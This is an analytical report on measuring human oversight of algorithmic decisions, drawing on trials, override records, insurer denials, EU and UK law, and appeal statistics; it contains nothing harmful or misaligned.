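The county's child protection agency receives reports of suspected abuse or neglect, and teams of about five social workers decide which families to investigate. An algorithm scored each child from 1 to 20 on the likelihood that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. It drew mainly on the family's history with the agency and did not use the new allegation. The researchers randomised 4,681 children by household, so that a child who was reported again stayed in the same group. Teams could see the scores for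 one group but not the other. They could ignore the scores, but their notes show that they looked at them in at least 73% of the decisions where scores were visible.

Teams with the scores investigated about the same share of families as teams without them, roughly 30%, and were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children. In both groups, the chance of an investigation was almost unrelated to the score. An auditor who measured influence by how closely decisions tracked the algorithm would have found no influence.

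The children's later hospital records suggest otherwise. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although that result on its own could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Among children whom the teams chose not to investigate, later harm was lower when the teams had seen the scores, which suggests that they had become better at recognising which children were safe. When teams with scores did send investigators, the investigators found injuries on 11% of children, compared with 6% for teams without scores. The evidence is only suggestive, because several of these results are close to the usual significance threshold and the researchers had not specified the index in advance.

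The teams' notes are some evidence of how this worked. When teams had the scores, they more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes in the family's situation. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised a long history and so left more time for the new allegation. These social workers seem to have neither followed the advice nor ignored it, which are the only two options in the mathematical model of advice discussed earlier.

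The teams also still had a large impact of their own. If the algorithm had chosen the 30% of children with the highest scores, and the teams' choices were unrelated to the scores, the two sets of choices would have differed for 42% of the children. Grimon and Mills could not test the algorithm alone, partly because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the family's history, so they estimated a best case, assuming that skipping families the workers had investigated would do no harm. Under realistic assumptions, workers with the scores did slightly better than this best case, but the difference was not statistically significant.

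### Oversight of a biased system

An official can have a large impact and still not provide the protection that lawmakers expect from human oversight. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

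One group decided alone, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the third had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. Professionals were still as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent its discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

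Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals followed the AI 55% of the time, whether or not it was biased. With two applicants in each pair, someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would agree with it 50% of the time, so the professionals were far from following it blindly. Their stated preferences, including one for applicants of their own nationality, affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one, so they kept their influence and used some of it to discriminate. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

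Since the professionals' pay depended on the applicants' performance, some may have deliberately followed the generic AI because they expected it to predict better. In interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, which training them to spot bias would do little to change.

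### Advice from language models

There is much less randomised evidence on officials who use language models in live cases. In the trial of analysts mentioned earlier, researchers randomised which answer the AI favoured rather than who had an AI. This design is useful once every official has an AI, because it doesn't need a control group without one. It measures how much the AI's choice of answer affects decisions, but not how officials would decide without the AI.

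The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes a trial with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. Participants faced four scenarios designed to trigger common errors, such as continuing with a failing project because of money already spent. Some had no AI, some could click for advice, some saw it by default, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. The AI could reduce errors, but its effect depended on its design and the type of error. The participants were members of the public, so the effects may differ in size for officials. But because the design mattered, an agency that tested advice behind a button and later displayed it by default would need to test it again.

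### Seeded errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice when other available evidence should also count. It can lead people to accept a wrong recommendation or miss a problem the system failed to flag. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of over-reliance in the research on judges. But ordinary cases are a weak test for over-reliance, because the AI may be right in most of them, and in a bail hearing nobody knows the right answer at the time.

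In a seeded-error test, testers put recommendations they know to be wrong into a reviewer's normal queue and count how many the reviewer catches. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests using such tests to reveal officials who rubber-stamp an AI's decisions. Airport security has long used a similar method, inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

Some of the clearest results come from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), a commentary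 by researchers who run such studies, reports that bad AI predictions tend to make human experts perform worse. This evidence doesn't cover benefit officials or judges, but it shows that expertise alone is not enough protection against bad AI advice.

A catch rate is hard to interpret on its own. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch every seeded error, so testers need to know how often the reviewer rejects correct ones. Some errors are hard to spot with or without an AI, so other reviewers should assess the same files with no recommendation. If they get 90% right and reviewers who see the wrong recommendation get 60% right, the recommendation accounts for the 30-point difference. Small tests are also imprecise. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 seeded errors, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could easily be from about 67% to 89%.

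Seeding errors into an AI's advice can make reviewers check more carefully than they normally would. If the AI is normally wrong once in 200 cases and testers make it wrong once in 20, reviewers may become suspicious and catch a larger share of errors than in ordinary work. Spreading a few seeded errors over a long period reduces this problem. Testers must also stop any seeded error that a reviewer approves from reaching a real person, which is easier with fictitious files or closed cases.

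In a reply to *A few quick thoughts*, one researcher objects that such tests focus on expected failures that are easy to stage and ignore institutional reasons why oversight fails. An official may recognise a mistake but do nothing for fear of liability, or may report it to a department that responds too slowly. An official who follows the AI can blame the system if it is wrong, but one who wrongly overrides it has made the mistake themselves. Officials may fear liability less in an exercise, so they could have a high catch rate in tests but correct very few mistakes in practice.

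Testers could meet part of this objection by tracking what happens to each seeded error after review. Suppose a benefit agency seeds 100 wrongful refusals. Reviewers notice 80 and report 60 of those, and supervisors reverse 45, but only 20 before the claimant's rent would have been due. The agency would score 80% on the usual test, which counts the errors reviewers notice, but 20% on a test that counts refusals reversed in time to pay the rent. Testers would still have to work out why reviewers did not report 20 of the errors they noticed, and interviews might be more useful for that than a larger test.

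### Time, rules and the person concerned

Most trials end long before officials' habits settle. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence from Virginia that the effect of a sentencing algorithm's recommendations weakened over the years, which counts against the idea that deference always grows. The Colorado trial lasted 17 months and included too few children in each period to show whether workers were changing their approach. Repeating a trial every few years would help detect such changes, though the baseline shifts if officials lose skills in the meantime.

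Trials also hold the rules fixed. In Dane County, someone chose the formula that turns a risk score into a bail recommendation. If the county made the formula stricter, more defendants would face bail, even with the judge deferring to it as much as before. A legislature or agency can also turn advice into an obligation. Grimon and Mills note that Pittsburgh introduced mandatory investigations for families above a high-risk threshold. A trial of voluntary advice cannot measure the influence that social workers lose under such a rule.

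The people whom the decisions affect have almost no part in these experiments. To compare the accuracy of decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues need to assume that defendants do not know whether the judge saw the PSA, since knowing might affect their later behaviour. Defendants who do not know about a score cannot dispute it, so an experiment run this way cannot test whether disputing it would work. In Colorado, many families whom the teams decided not to investigate never learned that anyone had reported them.

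A different experiment could measure the defendant's own influence. Researchers could give judges mock files and randomly vary whether each file contains an AI recommendation and whether it contains a letter from the defendant's employer. Suppose the letter lowers the share of judges who require bail from 40% to 25% without the AI recommendation, but only from 40% to 35% with it. The AI would have cut the letter's effect from 15 percentage points to 5. A trial that varied only the AI recommendation, using files without letters, would find no effect on the bail rate.

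## Records of how often people overrule AI in practice

Trials cover a few offices for a limited time, but an agency's routine records can cover every decision for years. People most often use these records to calculate the override rate. This rate does not show whether reviewers changed the right results, and reviewers can also influence results without a recorded override.

### Polish job centres

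From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a simple algorithm to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help they could apply for. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, describes how it worked. The algorithm scored each of 24 pieces of information from 0 to 8. Some came from registration, and the rest were answers that a clerk picked from fixed lists during an interview. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help and people in profile III for very little. The algorithm was officially advisory, and the clerk made the final decision.

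Clerks seldom used their power to change results. Some accounts of the case put the share they changed below 1%, while *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) puts it at just under 4%.

Clerks had to do more work to change the software's result than to accept it. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by the same researchers, explains that the software recorded every change and made the clerk type a justification, while a clerk who accepted the result had nothing to write. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, adds in GISWatch's *E-government in the welfare state* (2016) that staff could change a result only in exceptional circumstances. *How context matters* (2025), a later study of the same clerks, argues that earlier research had focused on the mental limits that lead people to rely too much on machines.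 It finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and the technology itself also shaped how clerks oversaw the algorithm.

The low override rate does not mean that clerks trusted the algorithm. In an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44% of job centre staff called it useless in their everyday work. Many clerks treated the computer as the final decision-maker, but others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to suit the unemployed person. They could adjust it without an override by changing an interview answer. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 possible answers. If a clerk picked a different answer to get a different profile, the software would log an accepted recommendation. Clerks therefore probably had more influence than the override rate implies.

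The ministry had more influence than the clerks. Its internal documents show that it tuned the formula to put about 60% of unemployed people in profile II and 20% in each of the other two. It later quietly changed these targets to 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed, over twice the share of results that clerks corrected. Citizens eventually had an effect too. After a campaign by Panoptykon, Poland's Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government dropped it in 2019.

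### Claim reviews at Cigna

Review times can be informative even when nobody knows the override rate. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, used an algorithm to check the diagnosis on each claim against a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for that diagnosis. Claims that did not match went to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said that doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

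This comes to 100 hours of doctors' time, which limits how many claims they could have read properly. At most 1% of the claims can have taken two minutes or longer, because spending two minutes on each of those would have used all 100 hours.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team designed it, said that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that having doctors review each one would be inefficient. His defence has some force, because the people who write such a list also exercise judgement, and their decisions affect far more claims than any one reviewer's. When Cigna considered adding one nerve test to the list in 2014, its officials expected 17,800 more denials a year.

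But the people who write a list cannot know what is in a particular patient's file. Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary", but an outside reviewer later found that it was necessary. A doctor who had opened the file might have seen this too, but 1.2 seconds was not enough time to do so.

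Long review times are weaker evidence than short ones, since a file can sit open while the reviewer answers the phone. Even a reviewer who spends the whole time on the file may need longer. A later ProPublica article, republished by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, reports that Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, the approval an insurer requires before some expensive treatments. Debby Day, a former medical director at the company, recalled colleagues telling her they could not do a good job in that time.

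### Judges who overrule often

Frequent overrides can make decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), studied American bail judges who often departed from an algorithm's recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, with most of them doing no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

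As in the Wisconsin bail trial, the researchers could not see what jailed defendants would have done if released. But cases reached judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. The more lenient judges therefore released some people of the kind that stricter judges jailed, and the researchers used those people's later conduct to help estimate what the jailed defendants would have done.

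According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. These explanations are tentative because there were only 62 judges, about six of them in the better group. Their review also reports that judges in Virginia tended to depart from a sentencing algorithm's advice toward longer sentences for Black defendants, which suggests that some overrides introduced bias.

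All these judges had a large counterfactual impact, including those whose overrides did harm. A court could improve its average results by taking discretion away from every judge, but it would lose the contribution of the few who knew something the algorithm did not. To keep that contribution, the court would have to identify those judges, and it could not do so from their override rates.

### The same rate in different offices

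Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations to pay or refuse, and 50 of them are wrong. Each override either corrects an error or introduces one. The table compares an office that never overrides with three that each override 50 times.

| How the office overrides | Override rate | Wrong recommendations caught | Right recommendations rejected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
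| Only when the AI is wrong | 5% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctly half the time | 5% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| At random | 5% | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |

The office that overrides at random catches only two or three errors, because only 5% of the recommendations it rejects are wrong. It ends up with almost twice as many errors as the office that does nothing. In general,

errors left = W + n − 2c

where W is the number of wrong recommendations, n is the number of overrides and c is the number of overrides that were correct. Overriding reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct.

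This assumes all errors are equally bad. If officials override only refusals, and wrongly refusing a claimant is four times as harmful as wrongly paying one, the overrides do more good than harm as long as more than one in five is correct. An office could therefore reasonably accept more errors overall to reduce the number of serious ones.

A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If the AI improves and makes 5 errors per 1,000 decisions instead of 50, a perfect reviewer's override rate will fall from 5% to 0.5%, although she is as attentive as before. The rate would fall by the same amount if the AI stayed the same and she began missing nine out of ten errors.

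The override rate can also depend on which services have places available. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, examined records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. The researchers counted an assignment as an override when it departed from a rule they had inferred from past assignments, so the data do not show how caseworkers respond to an AI's advice. When people had recently moved out of one of these services and freed places, overrides more often sent households there. Caseworkers also overrode more on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules might explain that.

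Their mathematical model shows why scarcity matters. For example, suppose a caseworker has two cases left but can override only once. In half of all cases an override would achieve nothing, and in the other half it would bring an average gain of 10. Saving the override for the last case is therefore worth 5 on average, so she should pass up a gain of 4 today. If a second place opens, allowing another override, she should take that gain. Her judgement of today's case is the same either way, but the record shows an override of it only if the second place opens.

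Pokharel and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, multiplying every possible gain by ten would not change the best override rate, because the value of waiting would rise by the same factor. Two agencies could therefore have the same override rate even if one agency's overrides did ten times as much good.

### What agencies need to log

To tell whether its reviewers exercise judgement, an agency needs to record their opinions before they see the AI's advice. Suppose two offices each review 200 files, and reviewers write down a provisional decision on each file before seeing the AI's recommendation and making a final decision. Both offices override 10 recommendations. In the first office, reviewers initially disagreed with the AI on only those 10 files and kept their decisions. In the second, they initially disagreed on 60 and switched to the AI's recommendation on 50. Both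 offices have an override rate of 5%, but the AI changed a quarter of the second office's decisions and none of the first's.

The AI may have been right about those 50 files, so deferring to it is not necessarily a failure. Writing down a first opinion may also make people more likely to stick to it. An agency could limit this effect, and the extra work, by asking for provisional decisions on only a random sample of files.

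The Polish case shows that the log should include any changes a reviewer makes to the information the AI uses. The log should also record the time spent on each file, because an average of four minutes could mean four minutes on every file, or an hour on one file in fifteen and no time on the rest.

Asking reviewers for reasons would help distinguish overrides that correct the AI from those made to fill an empty room. But if reviewers must explain only their overrides, they have an incentive to agree with the AI. An agency could remove this incentive by also requiring reasons for a random sample of acceptances, without telling reviewers in advance which ones would be chosen. The stated reasons may still be inaccurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research on American trademark cases in which courts said they applied tests with up to thirteen factors but seemed to use only two.

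An agency can tell a useful override from a harmful one only by looking at later outcomes, and it needs outcomes for accepted recommendations as well. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can be learned from such data. It analysed logs of 5,269 meetings at Georgia State University, where software alerted advisers to students at risk of dropping out and the advisers decided what to do. Five advisers recorded their interventions from a list of 20, such as telling a student to correct her timetable or see her instructor. The alerts did not recommend particular interventions, so advisers had nothing to override.

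Schechtman and colleagues compared students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm. If those who received a given intervention later had the same grades and dropout rates as those who did not, there was no sign that advisers had used anything beyond the data. Outcomes differed for five kinds of intervention, and the researchers estimate that two in three of the advisers' interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted". However, a helpful intervention given to students at random would also produce a difference in outcomes, and the researchers prove that records of this kind cannot establish expertise by themselves. The advisers' notes support the researchers' interpretation, since they often mention money problems and personal circumstances that were not in the algorithm's data.

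Language models complicate the record further. Tuite (2026) reports in *Digital Welfare & the Limits of Human Oversight* that public employment services are increasingly moving towards them. If a model drafts a decision letter, nearly every official will edit something, so an agency would need to count only the edits that changed the outcome. If an AI agent handles whole cases, the agency must also choose whether to calculate the override rate from all cases or only from those an official reviewed. For example, if the AI settles 900 claims itself and refers 100 to an official who changes 20 of them, the override rate is 20% of reviewed claims but 2% of all claims.

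### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that a contract requires or that national law authorises. An institution can stay outside the article by involving a person in the decision, so the article's reach depends heavily on how much that person must do. Research often uses a demanding standard. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), for example, defines human intervention as mediation by someone with the competence and authority to change the algorithm's output.

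In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts, and argued that only the banks made decisions. In the case before the court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

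Under this test, records of overrides become legal evidence, but the court set no numerical threshold. A high rate of agreement would not by itself show that a lender draws strongly on a score, because the lender, like the Wisconsin judge, might often have reached the same conclusions without it. Ideally, there would also be evidence of what the lender's staff would have decided alone, which is another reason to record provisional decisions.

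The EU's AI Act regulates the design of AI systems as well as individual decisions. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits, credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

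Article 14 covers what overseers can do, so a system could comply even if nobody ever reversed an output. That is partly sensible, since a legal quota for overrides would encourage arbitrary ones. But Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws neglect the quality of oversight and how overseers fit into the organisation. The Polish algorithm had an override function, but the organisation around it discouraged people from using it.

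Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also relaxes earlier restrictions by allowing most solely automated decisions as long as the institution provides safeguards, such as human intervention on request. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that involve sensitive data, such as health records.

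American insurance regulators apply a similar idea under state law. Maryland's regulator told ProPublica that if Cigna's doctors were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output, they would find it difficult to comply with the state's rules, which require company doctors to evaluate each case objectively and flexibly. As with Britain's new test, compliance depends on what the reviewer did, so an institution that doesn't record review times or reasons would struggle to prove that it complied.

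### Do oversight rules protect people?

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) and argued that such policies can do harm. In his view, people are mostly unable to perform the oversight that the policies expect, so the policies legitimise flawed algorithms. An agency can answer any objection by pointing to the official who has the final say, and that official takes the blame when something goes wrong. Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that their form of oversight works, before a public body approves it.

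The Polish case fits this argument well. For five years the ministry could call its algorithm advisory, although clerks accepted nearly all its results and the scoring rules were secret until a court ordered their release. The clerks' power to overrule the algorithm did little to fix the scheme's defects, and the scheme ended only after a constitutional ruling.

The best argument for keeping human reviewers is that they sometimes do the job, as the Wisconsin judge, the Colorado social workers and a tenth of the judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study seem to have done. Removing reviewers from a flawed system would also leave it in use with nobody there to notice an absurd result. On this view, where oversight is weak, reviewers should get more time, better information and protection when they disagree.

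These successes are consistent with Green's proposal, which would allow oversight that has evidence behind it. The remaining disagreement is about what to do before there is evidence. Someone who thinks even a distracted reviewer catches a few disasters will want a reviewer from the start. Green worries that having a reviewer will persuade everyone else to stop looking for problems. His view seems stronger for new systems that an agency could delay without much harm, and weaker for systems already in use, where removing the reviewer would not make anyone reconsider the algorithm.

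### Whether people could still do the work

A right to overrule an AI is less useful if nobody could do the job without it, which depends partly on having enough staff. Cigna's doctors spent 100 hours on the 300,000 claims they denied over the two months. At four minutes per claim, they would have needed 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full time. Muney said that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors. Such an insurer would need months to replace the work its software does, even though it could switch the software off in an afternoon.

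Skill is harder to measure, and the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can develop into bowel cancer. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help detect adenomas in late 2021. Doctors continued to do some examinations without the AI. The share of unaided examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

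Something other than the AI might have caused the fall, since the study compared two periods and did not randomise which doctors were exposed. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The doctors may also have been busier after the AI arrived, since the sample contains 795 examinations from before and 1,382 from after, including those done with AI. All 19 doctors were very experienced, and the results might differ for trainees.

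Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill, since three months is a short time to forget something learned over thousands of examinations. They may instead have looked less carefully on days without the AI because they had become used to its help. Repeating the measurement after several weeks without AI would help show which happened, because attention should recover faster than skill. A loss of attention would also be easier to reverse, since an institution can restore attention much more easily than it can retrain its staff.

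Public agencies could similarly test their reserve capacity by having an office work without its AI for a few randomly chosen days each quarter and recording how many cases staff complete and how accurately. The test needs a baseline from before the office adopted the AI, and it needs to include recent recruits, who may never have done the work unaided.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) offers a theory of how an organisation might lose the habit of checking AI output even though nobody wants that. Each person who relies on AI without verifying its output saves time, while undetected errors mostly harm others. Suppose ten officials share a database, and checking an entry takes one official 3 units of effort but benefits each of the ten by 1 unit. Nobody gains by checking alone, but if all ten check one entry each, everyone is 7 units better off than if none do. This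 is a prisoner's dilemma, in which choices that are sensible for each person leave everyone worse off. Hila calls the result "sociotechnical lock-in" and argues that communication and institutional norms can prevent it. The paper is theoretical and includes no estimate of how often lock-in happens.

Hila also draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on thresholds, which shows how suddenly a norm can collapse. Suppose one of the ten officials always checks, another checks if at least one colleague does, another if at least two do, and so on up to an official who checks only if all nine others do. At first, everybody checks. Then the official who always checks retires, and her replacement never does. The official who needed all nine others to check now sees only eight checking and stops. That leaves too few for the next official, who also stops, and so on until nobody checks. The office's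 override rate falls to zero even though the AI has not improved. If the others still remembered how to check, hiring one person who always does would reverse the sequence.

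## Appeals and whether they change decisions

When officials stop checking an AI's output, the people it affects may be the only ones left with a reason to look for errors. Agencies, insurers and platforms already count appeals and reversals, so there is more data on contestability than on most other kinds of influence. But the figure they publish most often, the share of appeals that succeed, is a poor measure of contestability.

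### Contesting a decision and changing oneself

Researchers disagree about how much the word "contestability" should cover. Alfrink and colleagues, in *Contestable AI by Design* (2023), apply it to systems that remain open to human intervention throughout their lives, from design onwards. On this view, a public hearing on whether a city should buy a fraud model is part of contestability, and so is a claimant's appeal. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, prefer a narrower definition: the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision about her be revoked. They treat the question of whether to use a model at all as a separate matter, because it calls for evidence about the whole population rather than about one person's case. (Some computer scientists mean something else again, such as Yin, Potyka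 and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, who adjust a model's weights until it gives the desired output.)

The narrow definition is easier to measure, but giving people information does not by itself reverse a decision. A measure of people's practical ability to contest decisions also has to include what happens when they use that information.

Contesting a decision differs from recourse, which means changing one's own circumstances to get a better result next time. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because its records show two missed payments. If the records are right, the applicant can pay off her debts and apply again in a year, which is recourse. If the missed payments belong to someone else with the same name, she needs the bank to reverse its decision. Advice on recourse assumes that the decision was correct, so a bank could give every refused applicant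 good advice and still offer no way to correct a mistake.

Recourse and review also require different facts. As Huang and Grote point out, an applicant can't change her race, so learning that it affected the result is useless for recourse. But learning that she would have got an interview if she were white gives her a strong reason to demand a review.

### What would justify a reversal

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) turns the narrow idea into something researchers can calculate. It judges decisions by the decision-maker's own standards. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and accepts anyone whose probability of repaying is above 80%. A refusal is "normatively" incorrect if the applicant would have repaid. It is "epistemically" incorrect if her probability of repaying, given accurate information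 of the kind the bank considers, is above 80%. The bank can make the second kind of mistake because its model estimates badly or its file on her is wrong. She can rarely prove the first kind, since nobody can observe whether she would have repaid a loan she never received.

The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that should lead a bank to reverse a refusal. The simplest is an error in the applicant's file. If she can see her data and rerun the model with the correct values, and the result changes, a bank that trusts its model has to accept that the refusal was wrong.

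She could also show that equally good models give different answers about her. Suppose the bank trains 100 models in the same way, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and 30 of them would approve her. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. The bank could reply that the other 70 would refuse her. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence sufficient to trigger a review from evidence sufficient to overturn a decision, and a 30% chance of error seems sufficient only for a review. The method also misses errors that all the models share. If they were all trained on the same biased records, all 100 might refuse her, and the calculated minimum chance of error would be zero.

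Finally, she could present facts that the model never considers. A student flagged for cheating by software might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, but their proof holds only for a threshold of 50%. Suppose the bank with the 80% threshold thinks every applicant is 81% likely to repay. It lends to all of them, and 19% of its decisions are wrong. New evidence then shows that half are 79% likely to repay and half 83%. The bank now refuses the first half, most of whom would have repaid, and 48% of its decisions are wrong. The bank is still better off by its own standards, because an 80% threshold implies that a default is four times as bad as a lost customer. But someone who only counted errors would conclude that the new evidence had made the decisions worse.

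The paper tests its ideas with proofs and a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. In one example, a model refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. This inconsistency shows that the model makes mistakes about similar applicants, but the refusal could still be correct. Because no real person appealed, the paper establishes what evidence ought to justify a reversal but doesn't measure how often institutions would accept it.

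EU law gives people some rights to this evidence. When the GDPR permits a solely automated decision because of a contract or the person's consent, Article 22(3) entitles that person to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the right to contest means little unless people can access their data, test corrected values and get information about disagreement among models. They conclude that the GDPR arguably already requires all three, though this is an interpretation rather than settled law.

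### From a wrong decision to a corrected one

A person has to get through several steps before an appeal can help her. Suppose an agency that uses AI wrongly refuses 1,000 people.

| Step | People remaining | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agency wrongly refuses them | 1,000 | |
| They know about the decision | 900 | 90% |
| They know that AI was used | 500 | 56% |
| They see a ground for challenge | 200 | 40% |
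| They appeal | 100 | 50% |
| They win | 80 | 80% |

Appeals succeed 80% of the time, but the agency has corrected only 8% of its errors. If it granted every appeal, it would still correct only 10%. If it instead disclosed its use of AI to everyone it refused, and the percentages at later stages stayed the same, it would correct 16%. Making appeal hearings fairer therefore helps much less than it seems to when most people drop out before the hearing.

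Some people never start an appeal because they do not know that AI was involved in their case. A job applicant may not find out that software discarded her application before anyone read it, and Universal Credit claimants do not learn that a model flagged them. A claimant can dispute a wrong income figure without knowing what software used it, but she needs to know about the model to argue that the model is at fault.

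The last step is to check whether successful appeals change the rule. If the 80 successful appeals lead the agency to find and fix the fault that caused all 1,000 errors, it can reopen the other 920 cases and avoid repeating the errors next year. If it corrects only the 80 cases, it may wrongly refuse another 1,000 people.

### Refusals of medical care

American health insurance provides some of the best data on this chain. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The government pays the insurers a fixed amount per member, which gives them a reason to refuse expensive care. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests for prior authorisation in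 2024. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of these refusals, but the insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

The table compares this with three other sets of refusals. The figures on nursing care come from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers 19 insurers. The figures on Affordable Care Act Marketplace plans come from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*.

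| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 81% | 9% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorisation, 2022 | 6.4% | 29% | 2% |
| Marketplace plans, claims for payment, 2024 | Under 1% | 34% | Under 0.4% |

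The figures in the first row are close to the imaginary agency's, but all 1,000 of the agency's refusals were wrong, whereas many of the insurers' refusals were presumably right. To find out how many of their errors the insurers corrected, someone would have to check refusals that nobody appealed.

HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts and doctors reviewed the files, and the report estimated that 13% of refusals were for care that met Medicare's rules. Within three months, insurers reversed some of these wrongful refusals, amounting to 3% of all refusals. They reversed every wrongful refusal in the sample that someone appealed, but left about three-quarters of all wrongful refusals in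 place over that period.

These estimates rest on a small number of wrongful refusals and leave out any reversals that came later. They also count late corrections the same as prompt ones. One patient with endometrial cancer waited five weeks for a scan to assess how far the cancer had spread, although the inspectors' doctors found that the original request contained enough information.

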